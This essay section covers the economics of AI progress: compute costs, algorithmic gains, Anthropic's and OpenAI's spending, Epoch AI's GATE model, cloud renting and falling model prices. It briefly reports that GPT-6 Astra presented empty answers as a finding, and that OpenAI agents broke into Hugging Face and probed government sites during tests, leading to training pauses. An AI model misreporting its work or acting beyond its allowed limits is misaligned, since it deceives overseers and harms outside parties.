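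This changes the estimate of how far AI would have progressed if training budgets had stayed at AlexNet's $1,000. Cheaper chips alone would have provided about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by 2026. If algorithms had improved 22,000-fold, that would be equivalent to 7 × 10²³ FLOP with 2012 methods, more than the compute used to train GPT-3. If small models gained less than a hundredfold, it would be equivalent to less than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The comparison is rough because Gundlach and colleagues studied language models and used their own definition of small, but it suggests that much of the algorithmic progress would also have been lost without larger budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly concludes that policies limiting algorithmic research would probably do little unless they also limited compute.

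Compute also affects how fast researchers make discoveries. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of AI researchers by only a few orders of magnitude, so hardware growth probably explained more of the progress. Another commenter replied that a constant number of researchers still makes new discoveries every year. Algorithms can therefore keep improving even if the number of researchers doesn't grow, so slow growth in that number doesn't show that ideas matter little.

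Whitfill and Wu's two estimates correspond to the two sides of this dispute. If people and compute can easily substitute for each other, a halt in compute growth would slow the search for better algorithms without stopping it. If large experiments are indispensable, the search can't speed up without more compute, however many people join it. At the prices used earlier, a single experiment a tenth the size of a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs over $22 million, so no laboratory can afford many and universities can't afford any.

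### AI systems as researchers

AI systems may soon change the supply of researchers far more than hiring could. Suppose they did the work of nine researchers for every human researcher, while research computing stayed the same. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, with labor and computing weighted equally, research effort would rise 4.6-fold if labor can easily replace computing (σ = 2.58). It wouldn't rise at all if large experiments are indispensable (σ = 0).

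In 2026 coding agents took on far more of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic, but that is weak evidence that they find better algorithms. Epoch AI's trial tested their judgement more directly, and in it GPT-6 Astra presented empty answers as a finding. An agent that makes such mistakes can still save a researcher time, but somebody has to check its work, and a mistake in a $22 million experiment would be expensive.

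Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models. The first reasoning models came out before coding agents were in heavy use, so the acceleration is better evidence that one good idea can change the pace of progress than that AI is already speeding up research. Reasoning still needs a lot of extra compute whenever a model answers.

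If AI systems become good enough to do research unaided, better algorithms could produce better AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms, all without new chips. Forethought thinks that algorithms whose gains grow with scale could count for or against such a feedback loop. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would lose the gains that come from training ever larger models. But that stock is now so large that a new algorithm of this kind might bring a bigger gain than the transformer did when it was new. The loop might also start at the companies with the most computing power, because they could run the most AI researchers and test the most of their ideas.

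## What makes companies pay, and how cloud computing spreads the cost

Anthropic earned $41 million in 2023 and spent $433 million on compute, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Customers' payments covered less than a tenth of the compute bill, and investors paid the rest because they expected later models to earn far more.

### What a small chance of success is worth

A company should keep investing as long as it expects the next dollar to return more than its cost of capital, the yearly return that investors demand for taking the risk. A whole project is worth funding if:

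p × V > I

I is the outlay, p is the chance of success, and V is what the profits would be worth today if the project succeeded. Investors value a later profit less than an earlier one, so each year's profit counts as:

profit in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t

where r is the cost of capital. V is the sum over all years.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the world's total pay at about $50 trillion a year. If an AI system could do a tenth of that work and its developer charged a fifth of the wages it replaced, revenue would be $1 trillion a year. If running the system took half of that, profit would be $500 billion a year. Suppose the first profit arrives in six years and profits last for ten years. The table shows the most a developer could spend today and still expect to break even.

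| Chance of success | Cost of capital 10% | Cost of capital 15% | Cost of capital 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $19 billion | $12 billion | $6 billion |
| 5% | $95 billion | $62 billion | $29 billion |
| 10% | $191 billion | $125 billion | $58 billion |

At a 15% cost of capital, a 1% chance of success would justify spending more than the $7.33 billion Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

By the table's figures, a developer that already has a 1% chance should spend another $12 billion only if that raises the chance to 2%. Competition could also destroy the profits. If several companies reached the same ability within a few months, they might cut prices until customers kept nearly all the benefit.

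The same numbers show why a company might not wait for cheaper chips. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of success and costs $10 billion, nearly all of it for compute, whose price falls by a factor of 1.35 each year. At a 15% cost of capital, starting a year later would save about $3.6 billion in today's money, because the chips would be cheaper and the company would pay for them later. But the profits would also arrive a year later, which would reduce their expected value by about $16 billion. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the project cost more than about $46 billion and no rival got there first. In 1998, when Moravec saw little to gain from hurrying, hardly anyone expected such profits, so companies had almost nothing to lose by waiting.

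### From better models to more computing

A better model attracts customers, and those customers help attract investors. Money from both pays for more computing, which helps to produce the next model. Anthropic's accounts show this loop speeding up. The 2026 figures in the table come from reports on its updated share prospectus in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

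| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $10.56 |
| 2024 | $386 million | About $2.4 billion | About $6.30 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $7.33 billion | $1.60 |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | $0.57 |

Much of Anthropic's revenue growth came from existing customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spends roughly $900.

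Anthropic could have made a large profit by serving these customers and developing nothing new. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 serving them cost $2.4 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion. After partners' fees and marketing, Anthropic had $10.8 billion left, about 66% of its revenue. It spent all of that and $693 million more, mostly on research and development. That makes sense only if the company expects new models to earn more than they cost, or expects to lose its customers without them.

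The loop also works with a delay. Anthropic links its higher revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so its spending in any quarter depends on what it expected at least a year earlier. If demand exceeds its forecast, the company runs short. In the third quarter of 2026 it paid $5 billion for short-term capacity, which it described as much more expensive than multi-year agreements. Its compute bill reached $9.9 billion, and revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the previous quarter to about $1.71.

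OpenAI hasn't published accounts like these. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relies on unnamed sources for that figure. If the figure is right, OpenAI earns about as much as Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. OpenAI's spending is better documented, because its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

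Neither company owns most of the machines it uses. The largest owners are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results that the four companies planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, 77% more than the year before. Fortune reported in July that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital expenditure by all companies is approaching 1% of the world's yearly output.

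### GATE, a model of the whole loop

Epoch AI turned this loop into an economic model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE). "Endogenous" means that the model calculates how much people invest in AI instead of taking it as given. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, divides the model into three parts.

In the first, money buys chips and funds research that improves hardware and algorithms. Better algorithms let every installed chip do more, but benefiting from better hardware requires buying new chips.

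In the second part, more effective compute allows AI to do a larger share of all tasks. The paper credits this idea partly to Moravec's 1976 essay, so the best-known formal model of AI investment rests on his premise that ability grows with computing power. A developer can also make up for a smaller training run by letting the model calculate for longer when it works:

capability = training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

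With m = 2, a model trained on 10³⁰ FLOP that uses 100 times the normal inference compute is as capable as one trained on 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks this tradeoff holds only over a few factors of ten.

The third part combines AI workers with people, buildings and machines to produce the world's output. Some of that output is reinvested in AI, and the cycle repeats.

GATE also makes cheaper chips depend on money. Its equation for hardware research is:

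yearly growth of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

H is the amount of computation a dollar of hardware provides, R is research spending, θ sets how productive research is, and λ sets how much extra spending helps. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so keeping H growing at a steady rate g requires research spending to grow at the rate g × φ/λ. For example, if φ/λ were 0.2, chips could keep improving by 35% a year only if research budgets grew by about 6% a year. Computer prices have therefore fallen partly because buyers paid for the research.

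A single imaginary planner makes every decision in the GATE model to maximize household consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly what its investments will achieve. The model also assumes that AI can do any task once it has enough effective compute, and that it can replace people without robots or other equipment.

With these assumptions, investment rises enormously before AI produces much. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which introduced the model, reported that spending on computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Even with pessimistic assumptions about research, AI could do most tasks within two decades. Potlogea and Ho put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. The planner spends this much because automating all work would be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, enough that achieving it even slightly earlier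 justifies buying a lot of chips.

Companies invested far less than $25 trillion in 2025. One possible reason is that an AI company keeps only a small part of the benefit it creates, but when Epoch AI built this into GATE, predicted first-year investment barely changed. Adding a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks reduced it from 24% of world output to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho say they can't fully explain the remaining gap. They suggest that investment may be too low, or that investors may be accounting for something the model omits. Actual investment has risen from about 0.2% of world output to almost 1% in under two years, but it would still need to grow more than tenfold to reach 15%.

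Epoch AI invited the economist Golub and the AI researcher Greenblatt to review GATE. Golub praised its distinction between better hardware and better software. Greenblatt thought GATE showed better than earlier models how revenue from AI could pay for more chip factories.

Other readers were less impressed. The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, were startled that its standard settings produced world economic growth of 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho agree that this is extremely unlikely. In *On Not Feeling the AGI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worried that because the model leaves out regulatory, legal and social obstacles, it misses the questions that matter most if AI doesn't take off suddenly.

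A reader of the same post raised Baumol effects, in which the work that machines can't do holds back the whole economy. GATE does allow for some of this, since its tasks depend on one another. In the standard formula for such dependence, automating a share a of tasks can raise total labour by at most a factor of:

(1 − a)^(1/ρ − 1)

With GATE's usual ρ of −0.65, unlimited AI labour for 30% of tasks would raise total labour about 2.5-fold if the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. But the model doesn't separate products that are easier to automate, such as software, from those that are harder, such as haircuts. According to the technical paper, including this distinction could make the bottlenecks worse.

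GATE's planner is the most serious problem for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Its investment decisions are based on the benefits to everyone, whereas companies care about their own revenue and worry about their rivals. According to the paper, GATE can't show how competition might make companies release a system sooner or hold it back. Epoch AI itself advises against treating the results as precise predictions. GATE gives good reason to think that very large investments could be worthwhile, but it can't be used to predict how much of that money companies will spend.

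### Renting computers by the hour

Cloud computing means renting computers in somebody else's data centre over the internet. A customer pays for the hours it uses, and the provider then rents the same machine to someone else.

Suppose an AI chip costs $42,000, including its share of the server and network, and lasts four years, or about 35,000 hours. Power and upkeep cost 40 cents per hour of use. A cloud company rents out the same chip for $2 an hour.

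| Hours of use in four years | Cost of buying | Cost of renting |
|---|---|---|
| 2,160 (one 90-day training run) | $42,864 | $4,320 |
| 10,000 | $46,000 | $20,000 |
| 26,250 | $52,500 | $52,500 |
| 35,000 | $56,000 | $70,000 |

A hypothetical laboratory that needs 1,000 chips for one 90-day run would pay $4.3 million to rent them or almost $43 million to buy them. Buying becomes cheaper once the laboratory keeps its chips busy more than 75% of the time. These figures are invented and ignore interest and the chips' resale value.

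The provider can charge so little only because its customers need the chips at different times. If it rents out each chip 90% of the time, each rented hour costs the provider $1.73, leaving a profit of 27 cents. At 60%, each rented hour costs $2.40 and the provider loses money.

Sharing chips through the cloud works less well when everyone wants them at once. If rents rise by 30%, as they did in 2026, buying becomes cheaper than renting for a company that uses its chips 55% of the time, instead of 75%. A company like Anthropic, whose customers want more than it can supply, would rarely leave its own chips idle, so it gains little from sharing. It still rents because data centres take years to build and cloud companies can pay for them with profits from their other businesses.

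Renting also lets computing power move quickly to whoever can earn the most from it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its rival xAI. The deal also covers part of a second site and costs up to $15 billion a year, twice Anthropic's compute bill for 2025. Anthropic got this capacity without anyone having to make new chips, but xAI lost the use of it.

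### Landlords who invest in their tenants

Cloud companies also provide much of the money that AI laboratories use to rent their machines. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and may add $20 billion, and Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud and about $114.5 billion on Google's over seven to ten years. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes that both companies also resell Claude and compete with it.

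In effect, the cloud company pays for part of its shares with computing. Suppose it buys $10 billion of shares in a laboratory, which spends $8 billion of that on renting the company's chips. If supplying the chips costs $5 billion, the shares have a net cost of $7 billion. Some agreements tie funding to computing more directly. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter article based on company filings, describes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing to Anthropic. Microsoft says that it has spent more than $100 billion on OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost*. That total includes $13 billion of direct investment and the cost of building and running data centres for OpenAI.

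These deals can give a laboratory with little revenue computing years earlier than it could otherwise get it, in return for a share of future profits. They also concentrate the risk. If customers stopped paying for Claude, Amazon would be left with less valuable shares in Anthropic and unrented chips at the same time.

Private companies now own most of the largest AI computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' share of these machines' total computing performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest had mixed ownership or were private projects that got more than a quarter of their money from a government. Companies publish less about their machines than governments and universities do, so the true shift may have been larger.

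In 1998 Moravec expected supercomputer owners to keep their machines for scientific calculations, mostly physics simulations. Many of the new owners rent them to anyone who can pay, including governments and universities. But few of the academics Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed had a budget for renting, so the change of ownership made little difference to most of them.

### Whether the cloud sped up progress

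Cloud computing clearly made computing cheaper for small users. If ten research groups each need a chip for a tenth of the time, they can share one instead of buying ten. This saves them as much as a tenfold fall in chip prices, which would take more than eight years at the historical rate.

The leading companies gain much less, since they keep their chips busy anyway. For them, the cloud mainly reduces the money they need upfront. By Cottier and colleagues' method, a three-month training run uses up only about 8% of a cluster's value. A start-up might pay about twice that to rent the cluster, still far less than buying it would cost. Anthropic, for example, could hardly have raised enough in 2023 to build its own data centres.

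Without the cloud, Google would still have had its own machines and many of the best researchers. It might have developed similar models more slowly, with less pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic, though nobody can test this. Competition seems to have mattered a good deal. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI sales grew more than fourfold in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown that hundreds of millions of people would use such a product. OpenAI had trained the model behind ChatGPT on Microsoft's cloud.

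The cloud has also let leading AI companies increase their computing power faster than the chip industry has expanded the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. OpenAI grew faster by taking an increasing share of a large pool of chips that other customers had already paid for. The cloud therefore sped up progress as well as influencing which companies made it, but this way of speeding it up can't last.

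### When the leaders run out of other people's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic together used roughly 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and their computing grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, the share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that, their computing can grow only as fast as the world's.

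Epoch AI calculates that the industry would then have to more than double its capital expenditure every year to keep the leaders growing fourfold, even with better chips. Three doublings would take yearly spending from $1 trillion to $8 trillion, or roughly 7% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI starts to make the whole economy grow dramatically faster, which also has to happen in GATE.

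If spending stopped growing, computing power would still increase for years. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power after a year in which the total tripled, so about 67 of the units are new. If companies keep spending the same amount and computing power per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, they add about 90 units the next year and 122 the year after. Ignoring chips that wear out, the total grows 1.9-fold, then 1.6-fold, and eventually 1.35-fold a year, matching the improvement in chips. Hardware trends would then set the pace, much as Moravec expected, though from a far higher starting point and with chips that households don't buy.

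Electricity may become a limit before money does. OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, tripling each year. The same growth to the end of 2030 would bring that to about 460 gigawatts, close to the average electricity use of the United States. OpenAI already expects slower growth. It forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI notes that 12 gigawatts would mean growing 2.5-fold a year.

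Financing depends on what investors believe. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and expects about half of that cost before December 2030. That is over $100 billion a year, compared with about $40 billion a year at the third-quarter rate of compute spending. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June and received about $79 billion from selling shares in November. Together these cover less than half of the cost expected before December 2030, so the rest has to come from revenue or new investors.

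Not all of the commitments are firm. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic can end its lease with SpaceX, xAI's owner, on 90 days' notice from 2027. But Anthropic must pay for other capacity even if it goes unused, while many of its customers can leave at any time. Five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue.

Investors and customers have had doubts throughout 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, which found that the value of their AI spending "didn't arrive". Anthropic's quarterly revenue still grew by almost half between the second and third quarters. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, describes worries about capital expenditure and weaker demand in the weeks before the company listed its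 shares, yet the $81.3 billion sale was the largest ever and the price rose on the first day. Investors were still willing to pay in November, but a change of mood could quickly raise the cost of capital. In the earlier example, raising that cost from 15% to 25% halves what a developer can afford to spend.

### The pauses of 2026

Revenue alone does not decide the pace of AI development. In 2026 the two leading companies sometimes stopped training and releasing models as fast as possible, even though they had more customers than they could serve.

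In the summer, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until 28 August, as OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models after further incidents, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within the limits its testers set.

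Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. According to The Indian Express, the company also disclosed in its share prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

These decisions slowed the companies down and probably reduced their revenue, but a company that cared only about profit might have paused too, because an AI system that attacks other firms can bring lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus about legal liability and damage to its reputation, and advocacy groups are already suing it and other developers over models that they say could cause catastrophic harm.

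The pauses were also short. Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter, which included its pause, than in the first half of the year. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and by November Hong was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's work. A few weeks' delay at one company hardly changes the date of human-level AI, especially if its rivals continue their work.

A longer slowdown could change it more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" before models become dangerously capable could greatly reduce the risk. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, he promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

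Anthropic's structure gives him some freedom to keep this promise. The company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the law requires it to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit. Its founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can choose most of the board. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to those that don't, along with the money those customers would have provided for its next models. Amodei therefore asked the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace their work. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

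## The difference between the first system, an affordable one and one at home

People use "arrival" to mean when the first human-level AI is built, when an ordinary business can afford one, or when one can run on a home computer. A long pause at the leading companies would delay the first of these events, but it might have less effect on the other two.

The first human-level system counts as soon as it exists, even if it costs a million dollars an hour to run and only its developer can use it. An affordable system costs less than hiring a person to do the same work. A home system runs on a machine that a household owns. The three will probably arrive in that order, but the gaps between them could be months or decades.

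Moravec's $1,000 threshold treats the affordable system and the home system as one. It is roughly what a household pays for a computer, whereas Grace's test of affordability alone gave about $1 million. Moravec could ignore the first system because he thought nobody would pay to build one before it was cheap. Companies that spend billions of dollars on AI can build the first system earlier, while households still wait for cheaper hardware or smaller models.

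### What an organisation would pay per hour

McCluskey's 2017 post on Bayesian Investor estimated that running a human-level system would cost $1,000 to $1 billion an hour in 2015 dollars, based on estimates that it would need 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP per second. He could imagine the American or Chinese military paying nearly $100 million an hour if it could predict the result. Since nobody could predict it, he expected buyers to wait until the price fell to between $100,000 and $1 million an hour.

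In McCluskey's worst case, the price must fall tenfold four times, from $1 billion to $100,000 an hour. If each drop takes 12 years, the wait ends in 2063. Near the middle of his ranges, with 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and a buyer willing to pay $500,000 an hour, the wait was already over in 2017. McCluskey admitted that no organisation seemed willing to pay that much at the time. He also expected a further delay, because developers would have to repeat something like raising a child many times before they got a good result.

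McCluskey's calculation is about the first system, because $500,000 an hour is more than any employee earns. Market incentives have changed a lot since that calculation. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 works out at about $4.5 million an hour. Although that covers training and serving all its customers rather than running one artificial mind, it is several times the most McCluskey expected anyone to pay.

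### A wage against the price of a current model

An AI system is cheaper than a worker if:

c + w × r < w × h

Here c is the cost of running the model on a job, w is the worker's hourly wage, h is the hours the job takes without AI, and r is the hours somebody still spends on instructions, checks and repairs.

Suppose an analyst who earns $50 an hour needs eight hours to write a report, which costs $400. A model doing the same job might read 500,000 tokens of new material and write 200,000. It would also reread earlier text at every step, which could total 20 million tokens, although providers charge much less for text they have already stored. These quantities are invented, but *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a paper that accounts for the AI work used to produce it, gives real prices for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. *WorkFactory* (2026), which trains models for professional tasks, gives October prices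 for Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on a gaming card.

| | Tokens | GPT-6 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New material | 500,000 | $1.25 | $0.02 |
| Stored text, read again | 20 million | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| Text the model writes | 200,000 | $2.00 | $0.46 |
| Total | | $7.25 | $0.88 |

GPT-6 Sol pays for itself if it saves the analyst nine minutes. But even a free model saves nothing if she has to spend eight hours repairing its report. None of the six models that Hong tested in November met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so quality, not price, keeps current models from replacing people in such jobs.

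The first human-level system could therefore be affordable from the start. GPT-6 Sol would have to cost 55 times as much per job to match the cost of the analyst. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on standard tests rises 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models get larger and reason for longer. At those rates, the price would rise 55-fold in about one and a half to four years. If human-level AI takes longer than that and the trend continues, the first system may well cost more than the people it could replace.

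Something similar has already happened with a narrower ability. Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, most of which a person can solve in minutes.

A developer must also recover the cost of training. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Since a company can copy a trained model, it can spread this cost over every job the model does. If a model cost $10 billion to develop and did a billion jobs, development would add $10 to the cost of each job. A developer with only a thousand customers could not recover the $10 billion.

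### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

If the first system is too expensive for most employers, the wait for an affordable one depends on how fast its running cost falls. Several groups have measured how fast the cost of existing AI abilities has fallen, and their results differ greatly.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given test score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025 among the models that offered the best score for the money. When they included every model, the price fell only about half as fast. They also found that some of AI's progress came from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores at a fixed price improved about half as fast as scores overall. Higher spending contributed much less to progress on the mathematics and programming tests.

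Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the lowest price of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold each year, based on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, answering 75% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly cost about 30 cents a question with o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

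An earlier Epoch AI study found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Gundlach and colleagues think their figure is lower partly because that study compared prices per token, which makes a model look cheap even if it needs many more tokens to finish a task. In an example from Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, a rate of a little over fivefold a year.

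Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with estimates of each model's ability, based on many tests, to calculate how the price of a given ability changed between January 2025 and July 2026. It fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). Companies hardly lowered the prices of existing models, so almost the whole decline came from new models that could do more for a similar price. There was no decline between January and July 2026. When Zhu removed six tests whose questions may have leaked into training data, the estimated decline dropped to about 30% a year.

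Zhu's result is lower partly because he averages over the whole market, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches each score. An employer who needs one job done can choose the cheapest adequate model, so the faster rates are more relevant to affordability. But those rates are for answering test questions, and an employer needs finished work. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that the full cost of finished work also includes failed attempts and paying someone to approve the result, and that it probably falls much more slowly.

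Zhu tried to measure the price per finished task, but his data don't show whether it fell or rose. His three estimates range from a yearly fall of 0.48 in the logarithm of the price to a rise of 0.79, and every interval includes zero. He had only one count of the tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all the earlier months. The series also covers just 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest. He withdrew the result on this question from the first version of his paper.

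The date depends heavily on the choice of rate. The table uses an assumed cost of $500,000 an hour for the first system, near the middle of McCluskey's range, and $50 an hour for an affordable one.

| Yearly fall in the price | Basis | Years from $500,000 to $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold | McCluskey's forecast for hardware alone | 40 |
| 1.7-fold | Zhu, list prices per token | 18 |
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure | 5.7 |
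| 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure | 4.0 |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye | 3.6 |

A less expensive first system would shorten the wait. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can build the web interface for a complex economic model, but at a cost of $50,000. If a person could do that job for $5,000, the AI would become cheaper than the person in a year to a year and a half at Gundlach and colleagues' rates, or in four and a half years at Zhu's.

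Prices can also change when the technology doesn't. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article suspected that investors were subsidising customers, in which case prices might rise again. Anthropic's accounts make this less likely as a general explanation, since its customers paid far more than it cost to serve them.

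If chips are scarce, their owners might charge nearly a full wage for human-level AI, however little it costs to run. For example, if employers wanted ten million artificial workers and the world's computers could run only one million, the highest bidders would get them and most employers would have to wait for more data centres. The shortage might not last long, because Epoch AI expects the computing that companies are building to support more AI agents than the United States has workers. But that forecast is for today's agents, and a human-level one could need much more computing.

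### A gaming card about eight months behind

Epoch AI found that models that fit on one top gaming card, such as the RTX 5090, match the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison uses four measures: GPQA Diamond; MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning; the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests; and LMArena, where people choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them.

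The table compares the highest scores of home models in the study, all from July 2025, with those of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 and GPT-5 from August 2025.

| Measure | Best home model | o1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 74 (EXAONE 4.0 32B) | 75 | 85 |
| MMLU-Pro | 82 (EXAONE 4.0 32B) | 84 | 87 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 53 (Qwen3 30B) | 52 | 69 |
| LMArena | 1,382 (Qwen3 30B) | 1,398 | 1,461 |

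By these scores, home models were about eight months behind. Epoch AI warns that the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. In its data, Microsoft's Phi 4, a home model from December 2024, answered 57.5% of the GPQA Diamond science questions correctly, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4, a frontier model 18 months older, answered 31%. Yet people on LMArena preferred GPT-4, which scored 1,275 against Phi 4's 1,258.

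The scores end in August 2025, and the lag may have changed since then. It could also be longer for human-level AI than for answering test questions, because long jobs involve a lot of text. A 27-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter leaves only 5 of the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes for the text it is working on.

Even a short lag wouldn't mean that consumer hardware determines how fast AI advances, because nobody trains these models at home. An RTX 5090 can run Qwen3 32B only because Alibaba paid to train it in a data centre. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of text, and Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running at 30% of its 16-bit speed, the card would need more than 3,500 years to do that much arithmetic, even if it had enough memory.

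Many home models also learn from larger ones. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. DeepSeek trained a model of the same size on answers from R1, a reasoning model about 20 times larger, and the smaller model scored 62 in January 2025. Both 32B models need the same gaming card, so better training accounts for the whole gain.

If companies stopped training larger models, home models would probably keep improving for a while and then run short of better models to learn from. If gaming cards stopped improving, data centres could keep training new frontier models, and better methods would still let the cards people already own run more capable models. The date of a home system therefore depends on frontier progress, which depends much less on home computers.

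Owning the machine doesn't necessarily make AI cheaper either. The analyst's report would cost $0.88 with a rented Qwen3.8-27B. An RTX 5090 can write at most 66 tokens a second with a model of that size, so the report would take at least 50 minutes and use about 7 cents of electricity. At one report a day, the savings would take almost seven years to cover the card's $1,999 launch price. Running the card day and night would shorten that to a few months, but few households have that much work for it. People have other reasons to run a model at home, such as privacy or freedom from a provider's rules, but an affordable rented system may be enough for someone who only wants the work done cheaply.

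### Consumers at the back of the queue

Gaming once paid for a large part of Nvidia's chip development. In the financial year ending January 2020, it brought in about $5.5 billion, half of the company's sales. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) reports that data centres accounted for $89 billion, or about 93%, of Nvidia's $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026. The remaining $7.2 billion came from gaming cards and everything else Nvidia sells.

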